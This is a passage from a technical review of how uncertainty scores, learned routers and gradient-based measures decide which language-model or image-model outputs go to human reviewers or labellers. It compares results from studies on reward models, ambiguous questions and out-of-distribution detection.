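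Repeating the analysis as if the check always gave the right answer raised the gain on GSM8K from 0.028 to 0.127, but on HotpotQA only from 0.043 to 0.052. Under that assumption, however, a router can decide from the true chance of error alone. A correct answer was worth 1, a wrong one −0.5, and each check subtracted 0.1, so checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1 / 1.5, or about 7%. This is Chow's rule again, and the second and third views agree.

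### Choosing who labels a preference

The same reasoning applies to training data. Developers often train a reward model, which scores a language model's replies, on judgements of which of two replies is better. These judgements can come from people or from another AI. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that decides whether a person or an AI judges each comparison. They collected both human and AI judgements on about 10,000 comparisons, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, and fitted a separate model to predict how well a given mixture would work. The router searches for the mixture with the best predicted result.

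The router's mixtures of human and AI judgements produced better reward models than either kind of judgement alone. Human judgements helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so people's time was better spent on those than on the most difficult prompts. The router measures the benefit to training, not to the user who receives a reply, so it is a better guide to what people should label than to what they should review.

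### Costly data and changing conditions

One objection is that the chance of error is easier to estimate than the benefit of a review. To estimate the benefit, the question-answering team would need to know how often its reviewers are wrong on each kind of question. If reviewers and model make mistakes independently, the team would need about 1,760 reviews ($8,800) to show with 95% confidence that the two-point gap on tax questions is below the five-point threshold, and about 190 reviews ($950) to show that the ten-point gap on refund questions is above it. A specialist would also have to establish the right answers.

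Active learning can reduce the number of trials and expert queries needed to train a router by using uncertainty to choose what it should learn from next. In a further ALFWorld experiment, with four possible actions, Zhang and colleagues tried only a quarter of the extra branches. Choosing the branches whose utility was most uncertain kept 92% of the improvement from trying them all, compared with 79% when choosing at random. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that choose among several experts, where ordinary training asks every expert about every example. Its algorithm picks one expert at random and is more likely to ask for an answer when the remaining candidate routers disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training with less than 40% of the queries.

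Changing conditions are a more serious problem. The theory in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, assumes that the inputs and the experts stay the same after training. In practice, new kinds of input can make both error estimates wrong at once.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned routers with five uncertainty scores on photographs of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Even on ordinary test images, one learned router got worse after deferring about 15% of cases and the other after about 40%. One had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model classified them correctly. With visual noise added, that router consistently deferred images the model had got right. The best uncertainty score came from SWAG, which samples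 plausible versions of a network from a distribution fitted during training, and it still worked on noisy images. Dropout did badly even on ordinary images, so uncertainty scores are not automatically safer than learned routers.

The test measured accuracy only on the images the model kept. It did not model reviewers' errors, so it could not show whether a deferred image would have received a better diagnosis. It does show that a router can learn a shortcut from its training data, which is a good reason to compare any learned router with a simple confidence score before using it.

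One response is to use uncertainty to decide when to trust the router. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, let the router return both "defer" and "do not defer" when it can't rule out either. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, estimate epistemic uncertainty and use it to switch between deferral policies as conditions change. Their methods did better than existing ones in fraud detection. The team could similarly use a score like BALD to spot questions unlike those the router was trained on.

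Reviewers' accuracy also changes with practice or fatigue, and the router itself can affect it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify galaxies that a router had deferred. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mixture, possibly because they began to doubt that so many answers could be the same. A reviewer's accuracy on a random sample may therefore differ from their accuracy on the cases a router selects.

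Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a router that accounts for changes in the reviewer's accuracy over a session and for the outcomes of recent cases. With simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of real image labellers, it was between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a router that ignored the changes. But the system gets feedback on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to someone whose accuracy has dropped, it cannot detect a recovery.

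## Whether high scores pick out a language model's mistakes

A team with no record of its reviewers' mistakes can't estimate how much a review would help, but it can still compute an acquisition score from the model's predictions. Sending the highest-scoring answers to reviewers makes sense only if wrong answers tend to score high, however valuable the labels for those answers would be.

Simple confidence scores ranked errors well on images, but language models add two difficulties. Developers usually adapt a single pretrained model, which makes it hard to get versions that disagree. Users also ask questions that have several right answers, or that nobody could answer without more detail.

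### An early test on reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the most direct early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Their 417-million-parameter reward model predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. They took 92,858 comparisons that people had already judged and hid the judgements. At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons at random, scored them and revealed the judgement for the one with the highest score, stopping at 4,096 judgements.

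The researchers compared random selection with three active methods.

- **Uncertainty sampling** chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%. With two options, this gives the same order as entropy.
- **Variance** used an ensemble of reward models and chose the comparison on which their probabilities varied most. Like BALD, it would be positive for question B, the unfamiliar one (about 0.2), and zero for A and C.
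- **Thompson sampling** picked one model from the ensemble at random and chose the comparison to which that model gave the highest reward.

Over five training runs, none of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 judgements, and when the researchers tested the models on summaries of news articles.

Poor scores could have caused this result, but it was also possible that all the comparisons were about equally informative, in which case no method could have beaten random selection. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human judgements and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities and measured how far each ensemble's prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and this error was 0.25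 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

A weak correlation may still be of some use to a team that reviews only the most extreme cases. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36, about a third of the comparisons in the top 2% for disagreement would be among the worst 10% for error. Random selection would find one in ten. (Gleave and Irving did not report results for the top 2%, so the real figure could be quite different.)

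Gleave and Irving's measure of error also differs from the one a review team would use. Suppose two summaries are equally good and half of all readers prefer each. A model that gives each summary a 50% chance of being preferred has made no error by their measure, but half the readers will disagree with whichever one it chooses. Confidence was a better guide to that kind of mistake. Trained on the full data set, the model gave well-calibrated probabilities, so people disagreed more often with the predictions it was less sure of. Low confidence could therefore have been used to route outputs to reviewers, although using it to choose which examples to label had not improved training. This counts against the view that the same score can be used for both purposes.

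### Ensembles built from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised last layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model relatively little, so the members probably kept the same gaps in what they had learned. Members that share an error from pretraining would agree on question B, much as dropout samples do under mode collapse.

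This suggests that a model that stays close to its pretrained starting point needs fewer labels, but that an ensemble of such models gives less information about their epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several language models separately or using thousands of ensemble members, but they tested neither idea, so the explanation remained a conjecture.

An earlier success is consistent with it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They trained an ensemble of reward predictors on the answers, each on a different random resample, and then sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the number of comparisons needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

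Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation, reported that it made performance worse in some tasks, and wrote that the expected value of the information would be a better basis for choosing queries. Their experiments differed from the Reddit one in task as well as in using predictors that did not share a pretrained language model, so the comparison is imperfect. A robot that is still learning keeps producing new kinds of movement, so an active method has more to find than it would in a fixed collection of similar summaries.

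### Newer ensembles and Bayesian layers

Most studies since 2025 report that active selection helps language reward models. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applied two criteria from statistical experimental design to the last layer of a reward model and obtained strong, stable results across several models and data sets. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also found that selecting pairs by uncertainty consistently beat standard training. The benefit of exploring uncertain pairs shrank as the reward model saw more data.

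The best evidence against Gleave and Irving's negative result comes from Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*. Their system uses disagreement to decide which prompts need an expensive judgement during language model training.

1. The language model writes 20 candidate replies to each prompt.
2. Each reward model in an ensemble votes for the reply to which it gives the highest reward.
3. The system computes the entropy of the votes. If eight of ten models choose one reply and two choose another, the entropy is 0.72 bits.
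4. A threshold divides each batch into prompts with high and low vote entropy. An oracle, which stands in for human judges, compares two replies to each prompt in the first group. The ensemble supplies the judgements for the second.

Training penalises each reward model for moving away from its own random starting weights. This keeps the ensemble varied, and Gleave and Irving thought their ensemble lacked variety.

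As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle at random. In three runs with a language model of one billion parameters, routing by vote entropy gave a higher average win rate at every matched number of oracle judgements. They also compared AERO with other training methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the replies. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% after 31,500 oracle judgements. The strongest rival reached 14.2% after 45,300. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied at 44.4%, but AERO used a third fewer judgements. (The researchers trained the larger model only once.)

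Active selection can therefore work with language reward models. But the experiment measured how good the language model became, not how often the ensemble was wrong about the prompts sent to the oracle. A prompt can be useful for training even when the ensemble's majority choice is correct. The oracle was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Human judgements are noisier, and Gleave and Irving blamed noise for the failure of uncertainty sampling.

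Vote entropy can also be high when the reward models nearly agree. If two replies are almost equally good, each model may put the odds that one is better near 50/50, and tiny differences between the models can then split the vote. AERO filters out such pairs, but removing the filter made little difference. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the most informative comparisons, while Gleave and Irving expected them to be less informative. Either view can be right, depending on whether plausible reward models disagree about how close the tie is.

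*RewardUQ* (2026) comes closer to testing whether uncertainty identifies errors. It compares four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a reward model: an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble that adapts every layer, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. Each method gives a range of plausible rewards for each reply. A prediction about which of two replies is better counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. The main score rises with the share of correct predictions that are confident and falls with the share of wrong predictions that are confident.

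The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a preference data set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that rely on a fixed language model improved substantially when that model had already been tuned to predict preferences. Larger models gained less than their size would suggest, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. The study did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better choices of what to label.

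Many systems still have the weakness that Gleave and Irving suspected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for instance, trains several small reward networks on the features of one frozen language model and uses the spread of their rewards as the uncertainty score. If those features leave out whatever distinguishes a good reply from a bad one, all the small networks will fail to detect it, and their agreement will be misleading.

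*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) comes close to using one score both to route outputs and to select training data. Its method sends pairs of replies to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain, and the paper describes the routing score as an acquisition function. The stronger model's verdicts guide the training of the language model that wrote the replies. The paper also suggests adding these verdicts to the reward model's training data, but leaves this to future work.

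### Several right answers and missing details

Unlike a reward model, which chooses between two replies, a question-answering model can write anything. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examined how this freedom affects uncertainty scores. Its data set contains 539 groups of three related questions. The first question in each group has one right answer. The second can be answered correctly in more than one way, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a necessary detail, such as which building the user means by "that building", so the right response is to ask. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked every one.

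The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five language models. They evaluated each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks how the quality of the remaining answers changes as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than random rejection, and a PRR of 1 means it orders the answers perfectly. For questions with missing details, any answer other than a request for clarification counted as an error. The table gives averages over the five models.

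| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with missing details | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 scores did worse on average on questions that weren't simple, but for opposite reasons. One reason is that uncertainty rises when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal, and it knows ten and is equally likely to name any of them, the entropy of its answer is 3.3 bits even though it can't be wrong. Semantic entropy doesn't help, because "camel" and "scorpion" have different meanings and so count as different answers. A router using these scores would therefore send correct answers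 for review.

When questions were missing details, the models picked one interpretation and answered confidently. They asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of these questions. Their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers, so a router would let most of these answers through without human review.

All four versions of the model were undecided on question A, the ambiguous one, but a real model may therefore put 95% probability on one reading. If every version favors the same reading, A will look the same as C, the routine question, and neither entropy nor BALD will flag A.

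With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, however, a few scores did slightly better when there were several right answers, perhaps because smaller models have often learned only one of them and repeat it. The problem also appeared in newer models. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 with five scores computed from the text of the answers alone. On GPT-5.6, a measure of agreement between sampled answers had a PRR of 0.62 for questions with one right answer and 0.18 for questions with several.

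### Telling the router about ambiguity

If ambiguity distorts the scores, a router might do better with a separate estimate of how ambiguous each question is. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this by training two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The system weights their predictions by the probability that the question is ambiguous, which can come from existing labels or from a classifier. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

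The table gives the PRR for answers from Qwen3 14B. Mutual information here measures how much the model's earlier answers influence its next ones when they are shown to it. Like BALD, it is meant to isolate the model's lack of knowledge.

| Data set | Uncertainty score | Score alone | With existing ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
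| AmbigQA | Highest answer probability | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| AmbigQA | Mutual information | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | Highest answer probability | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | Mutual information | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Ambiguity information helped in most cases, but knowing whether a question is ambiguous may not be the main reason. On TriviaQA, existing labels barely changed the PRR of mutual information, whereas the classifier's estimate raised it from 0.20 to 0.57. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have learned to recognise difficult questions, which would help to predict errors whether or not the questions were ambiguous. Another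 language model supplied the TriviaQA labels, so they may be unreliable. With all six scores available, the gains were at most 0.02. For these two data sets, the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results, which could make the figures slightly too favourable.

Mutual information, the score most directly aimed at excluding ambiguity, was almost useless for finding errors on AmbigQA, while the plain probability of the answer did well. This weakens the case for routing with BALD. But the score was computed from repeated prompts to one model, not from several plausible versions of it, so the result doesn't rule out that BALD itself would do better.

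A system can also use an ambiguity estimate to bypass the reviewer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had a language model rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, such as whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for pain, with no symptoms or medical history given. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise vague questions from the answering model's internal activations before it responds. When the classifier's score is high, the system asks the user for the missing details. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four open models. Because a language model wrote all the vague questions, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise its style, and real users' questions would be a harder test. Still, if the user can supply the missing detail, asking is probably cheaper than a $5 review and more useful than a reviewer's guess.

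### A comparison on the same models

No experiment described here computed entropy, BALD and expected model change for the same language model and counted the errors each one found. BALD is the hardest to include because it requires a distribution over the model's parameters. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that this distribution is hard to approximate for large language models, because they have so many parameters and outsiders often can't access them. Neither Gleave and Irving's experiments nor the ambiguity studies included expected model change, although other researchers have tried gradient norms on question answering.

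A decisive test would compute all three criteria on the same questions for several current models with public weights, then count the errors caught per review at the budgets real teams have, with plain confidence and random selection for comparison. For BALD, it would use both versions adapted from one pretrained model and versions pretrained separately, which would also test Gleave and Irving's diagnosis. Each question would need a label showing whether it has several right answers or lacks a necessary detail.

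Such a test would have to be large. The question-answering team reviews 2% of its answers, and 2% of the 1,617 questions in *Why Don't You Know?* is only 32. If 50% of the answers chosen with one score were wrong, compared with 40% for another, researchers would need about 385 reviews per score for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewing that many at a 2% budget would take roughly 19,000 questions, though fewer might be enough if the two sets of chosen answers share many members.

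The researchers should then retrain each model on the answers that each score selected. If BALD or expected model change caught as many errors per review as confidence did and improved the model more, a team could reasonably use that score to choose both what to review and what to label. If confidence caught more errors, the team should use it for review, even if another score is better for labeling.

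## Whether gradients reveal unfamiliar inputs that output probabilities miss

Of the three criteria, expected model change has been tested the least as a way to find errors. It would be most useful on unfamiliar inputs like question B, because the entropy of a single version of the model can't distinguish B from the routine question C. If unfamiliar inputs produced distinctive gradients, a team with only one model could still find B.

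Researchers disagree about whether long or short gradients should cause concern. Expected gradient length sends the inputs with the longest gradients to a human. GradNorm, introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), treats a short gradient as the sign of an unfamiliar image.

### Two ways to average a gradient

Expected gradient length averages the gradients' lengths, with the model's own probabilities as weights. GradNorm gives every label the same weight, averages the gradients first and then takes the length of the result. With *C* possible answers,

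GradNorm = length of [(1/*C*) × Σ gradient if the label is *y*].

GradNorm weights every answer equally, so its gradients cancel when the model gives every answer the same probability. A low GradNorm score can therefore mean that the model is undecided. Expected gradient length tends to be high in the same case, so the two methods agree there.

They do disagree about the feature vector *z* that enters the last layer. Let ‖*z*‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values in *z*, which is another way to measure its length. If the gradient's length is measured in the same way, the last layer gives

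expected gradient length = 2 × ‖*z*‖₁ × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),

GradNorm = ‖*z*‖₁ × Σ |*p*ᵢ − 1/*C*|.

The first formula multiplies the length of the feature vector by doubt, so a longer vector makes review more likely, whereas the second multiplies the length by confidence, so a shorter vector makes review more likely. Suppose that B's feature vector is half as long as those of A (the ambiguous question) and C because B is unfamiliar.

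| Question | Prediction for yes | Feature length | Expected gradient length | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| C | 95% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.9 |

GradNorm would send A for review first, then B, then C. Expected gradient length would put B last, behind C, the routine question. If unfamiliar inputs had longer feature vectors instead, only expected gradient length would put B ahead of C.

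### GradNorm on unfamiliar images

Huang, Geng and Li tested GradNorm on a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections (plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures) and belonged to none of those classes. The table gives averages over the four collections. AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, not wrong answers from right ones. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

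| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.793 | 77% |
| Energy, computed from the scores before softmax | 0.827 | 71% |
| Feature length alone | 0.747 | 71% |
| Output part of GradNorm alone | 0.817 | 73% |
| GradNorm | 0.863 | 55% |

Unfamiliar images had shorter feature vectors on average, and combining vector length with the output detected them better than using either alone. The combination improved on output probabilities, but more than half of the unfamiliar images still went undetected.

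The researchers also tried the gradient for the model's most probable label, the shortcut that Ash and colleagues use to select training data. Unfamiliar images now tended to have longer gradients, as the expected gradient length criterion would suggest, but their lengths overlapped heavily with those of familiar images. On one set of scenes, this score accepted about 95% of the unfamiliar images, which is no better than chance.

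GradNorm worked less well on larger networks. Within one family of networks, its AUROC fell from 0.85 at standard width to 0.79 at triple the width. This suggests it may also work less well on language models, which are much larger.

### Whether the gradient is necessary

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of average. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", the usual term for unfamiliar inputs.) Their ExGrad score is the same as expected gradient length. They used the ImageNet test and six pairings of small-image datasets. In one pairing, for example, a network trained on handwritten digits was shown house numbers. The table gives the average AUROC.

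| Score | Small images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Output part of expected gradient length | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Expected gradient length | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Output part of GradNorm | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy × feature length | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On small images, the scores that used only output probabilities did best. On ImageNet, including feature length raised GradNorm's AUROC from 0.816 to 0.864 but lowered that of expected gradient length from 0.799 to 0.694. This follows from the formulas if unfamiliar images have short feature vectors. That may not fully explain the result, because converting the output part of expected gradient length into a confidence measure and multiplying it by feature length also lowered its AUROC, to 0.748. Igoe and colleagues could not explain this result and suspected that the large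 number of classes played a part.

Whether unfamiliar inputs have longer or shorter feature vectors than familiar ones also varies. When a network trained on house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, expected gradient length scored 0.840, compared with 0.813 for its output part alone, while GradNorm scored 0.735, compared with 0.811 for its output part alone. The digits probably had longer feature vectors than the house numbers. A team would have to check which pattern holds for its own model before using either score.

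The score that performs best on ImageNet in the table multiplies energy by feature length and uses no gradient. Both quantities are available as soon as the model has produced its answer. Igoe and colleagues concluded that GradNorm works because it combines features with outputs, and that the gradient is just one way of combining them.

They also challenged the usual explanation for why gradient methods work, which is that an unfamiliar input would require large changes throughout the network because the network has not learned the right features for it. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. To test this, they designed a score whose loss includes a familiar training image from every class, so that the network could not reduce the loss just by changing its answer to one image. The last-layer version averaged an AUROC of 0.925 and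 the whole-network version 0.787, though the whole-network results varied widely between pairings. Huang, Geng and Li had found the same pattern with GradNorm on ImageNet, where the last layer reached 0.863 and all layers together 0.811. With ExGrad on small images, the two versions tied.

On this evidence, a team that wants to catch unfamiliar images has no reason to prefer expected gradient length. In the last layer, it combines uncertainty already present in the output probabilities with the length of the feature vector, which can lower the scores of unfamiliar images relative to familiar ones.

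### Speech clips that confidence scores pass over

The best evidence that gradients contain different information from output probabilities comes from the speech-recognition study by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind GradNorm). In that study, the gradient score's ranking of recordings appeared unrelated to entropy's, while the probability of the best transcript, another confidence score, ranked them much as entropy did. The gradient score may have differed so much from entropy because it also used the network's other layers, unlike the last-layer scores above.

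The difference helped somewhat in training. When the researchers added labels for 20% of the new recordings, the character error rate was 10.8% with random selection, about 10.2% with either confidence score and 9.6% with expected gradient length. At 40%, expected gradient length had almost no advantage over the confidence scores, with a rate of 8.7% compared with 8.7% to 8.8%.

The short clips that scored high on gradient length and low on entropy matter most for routing. If the model transcribed many of them wrongly, gradient length identified confident errors, but the study did not report the error rate for these clips. Its results therefore support using gradient length to choose training data, without showing whether a reviewer should see the same clips.

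### Squared gradient length as epistemic uncertainty

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) proposed a gradient score for language models. Like BALD, the score is meant to capture disagreement between plausible versions of a model, but it needs only one version. They measure disagreement by how much the probability of an answer varies between versions, and derive the score in three steps.

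1. Near the trained parameters θ\*, they approximate the answer's probability by a straight line: *p*(θ) ≈ *p*(θ\*) + *g* · (θ − θ\*). Here *g* is the gradient of the probability, which shows how fast it changes as each parameter changes.
2. The variance of this approximation is *g*ᵀΣ*g*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters. It records how much each parameter varies between plausible versions and which ones vary together.
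3. They assume that all parameters vary independently and by the same amount, σ². The variance then becomes σ²‖*g*‖². Since σ² is the same for every question, ranking questions needs only ‖*g*‖², the squared length of the gradient.

The aleatoric part is *p*(1 − *p*), which needs no gradient. For an answer of several tokens, *p* is the average probability of its tokens.

The equal-variance assumption in step 3 can change the ranking. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and two questions have gradients (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4). With both variances equal to 1, the scores are 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 and 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, so the second question looks more uncertain. If the parameters' variances after training were actually 4 and 0.25, the true values would be about 0.36 and 0.08, and the first question would be more uncertain.

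Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the alternatives to equal variances are worse, because a good estimate of Σ requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. They fine-tuned a small language model on newsgroup posts. When they estimated the variances from posts on a single subject, the scores for that subject were too low. Equal variances also matched the ranking of posts from an all-subject estimate more closely (a rank correlation of 0.98) than any single-subject estimate did (0.92 to 0.96).

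They also compared the score with near-exact calculations on small artificial classification problems, where the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In one series of networks, it fell from 0.97 with 12 parameters to 0.66 with about 17,000, then rose to 0.87 with about a million. The researchers expect the assumption to hold even better in language models, but their largest comparison used about 100 million parameters, and the language models they tested have billions.

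The gradient score is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but it can be highest for questions like A, on which every version agrees. In the last layer of a yes-or-no model, ‖*g*‖² equals 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²‖*z*‖², where ‖*z*‖ is the ordinary length of the feature vector. If that length is 1, the score is 0.125 for A and 0.0045 for both B and C. A scores highest because a probability near 50% is the most sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Only the covariance matrix could show that the training data had fixed A's probability at 50%, and the equal-variance assumption removes that information. Grünefeld and colleagues use gradients from the whole network, so the other layers could change this order.

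They then tested whether the scores predict wrong answers, using four language models with one billion to about 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers facts, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct. The combined score is a regression on both parts. The table gives the average AUROC.

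| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric part, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic part, squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both parts combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The gradient was nearly useless on TriviaQA. The researchers attribute this to models memorising false facts as firmly as true ones, so plausible versions of the model may not disagree about them. These confident errors are the ones a router most needs to find. On TruthfulQA, where popular and true answers conflict, the combined score did best, but most of its success came from *p*(1 − *p*), which uses only output probabilities. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.002 to 0.054. It raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 for Phi-4 but slightly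 lowered it for both Llama models.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 on TriviaQA here, whereas other studies with models of similar size report 0.74 to 0.81. Something in this set-up may have weakened it, so outperforming it is less impressive than it would be elsewhere.

The scores also failed to transfer between models. Grünefeld and colleagues fitted the regression on three models and tested it on the fourth, and the average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49. They attribute this to σ², which is unknown and differs between models. But a different scale in the fourth model cannot by itself explain an AUROC below 0.5 for the gradient alone, since rescaling a single score doesn't change its ranking. For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, the gradient's AUROC was 0.37, which is 1 minus the 0.63 it achieved when they fitted the regression on Phi-4 itself. The ranking was reversed because the regression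 fitted on the other three models associated longer gradients with correct answers. Differences in scale among those three may have caused this, or the relationship may really run in opposite directions in different models. Either way, a team would need labelled answers from its own model to know which end of the ranking to review, and would have to check again after replacing the model. The researchers say the results vary too much for reliable use on individual answers.

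### The direction of the gradient

A gradient's length reduces billions of components to one number. Some newer methods use the gradient's direction instead, or use both. *GradOrth* (2023), for example, projects an image's gradient onto a subspace computed once from the trained network. On a ResNet, it detected unfamiliar images better than the methods it was compared with on three of the four ImageNet test collections, and it came second on the other.

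Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, use direction to look for confident errors in language models. Their hypothesis is that a model learns a true fact from many different contexts, so small changes to its parameters barely affect the answer, but memorises a false one from a few unusual examples, which leaves it fragile. Their method treats the model's own answer as the correct label and computes the gradient for the main name in it. It then adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and computes the gradient again. The score is

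length of the first gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose two equally confident answers both have a first gradient of length 0.1, and noise leaves one with a similarity of 0.95 and the other with 0.4. Multiplying the length by one minus the similarity gives scores of 0.005 and 0.06, so the second answer goes to a reviewer.

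Liew and colleagues report that this score beat methods based on entropy and on the model's internal representations. They also measured the curvature of the loss directly and found it about 2.5 times as great for confident errors as for known facts. The theory is less convincing than the measurements because it assumes that the first gradient is zero, which would make the score zero for every answer.

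### Detectors trained on labelled mistakes

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, leave the choice of informative directions to a trained detector. It works as follows.

1. The system follows the user's question with a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply in every layer.
2. It averages these gradients separately over labelled questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. The averages serve as reference directions.
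3. For a new question, it computes the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the references, layer by layer.
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, uses the similarities to predict whether the model's answer is right.

In tests on eleven models with between one billion and 12 billion parameters, the detector correctly classified 71% to 78% of answers as right or wrong, from sets that contained equal numbers of each. Kamat and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 8 percentage points over the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for confidence and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. (The paper also claims a lead of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy in accuracy, but its own table shows about 3 to 6.)

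These results look far better than the 0.52 that Grünefeld and colleagues obtained on TriviaQA, but the methods have little in common. A raw score applies a fixed formula to every input, and what a high value should mean follows from the formula's derivation. A trained detector learns from labelled mistakes which patterns tended to accompany errors in one model. It can use a particular direction in a particular layer, but it needs those labels, and the patterns may not hold for new subjects or a new model. Success with a trained detector shows that gradients contain information about errors, but not that their length does. Grad Detect discards length altogether, so its results provide no support for expected gradient length.

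Grad Detect also scores the question rather than the model's answer, because it uses the same fixed reply for every question. In the experiments, each model always gave the same answer to a given question, so this made no difference. In a service that samples its answers, a right answer and a wrong one to the same question would get the same score.

The early layers also carried useful information. For the Qwen model with seven billion parameters, accuracy was 76.8% with all layers, 75.7% with the last five and 74.6% with the first five. In the image results, using the whole network often reduced performance. The results may differ because the detector used with Qwen can learn how much weight to give each layer.

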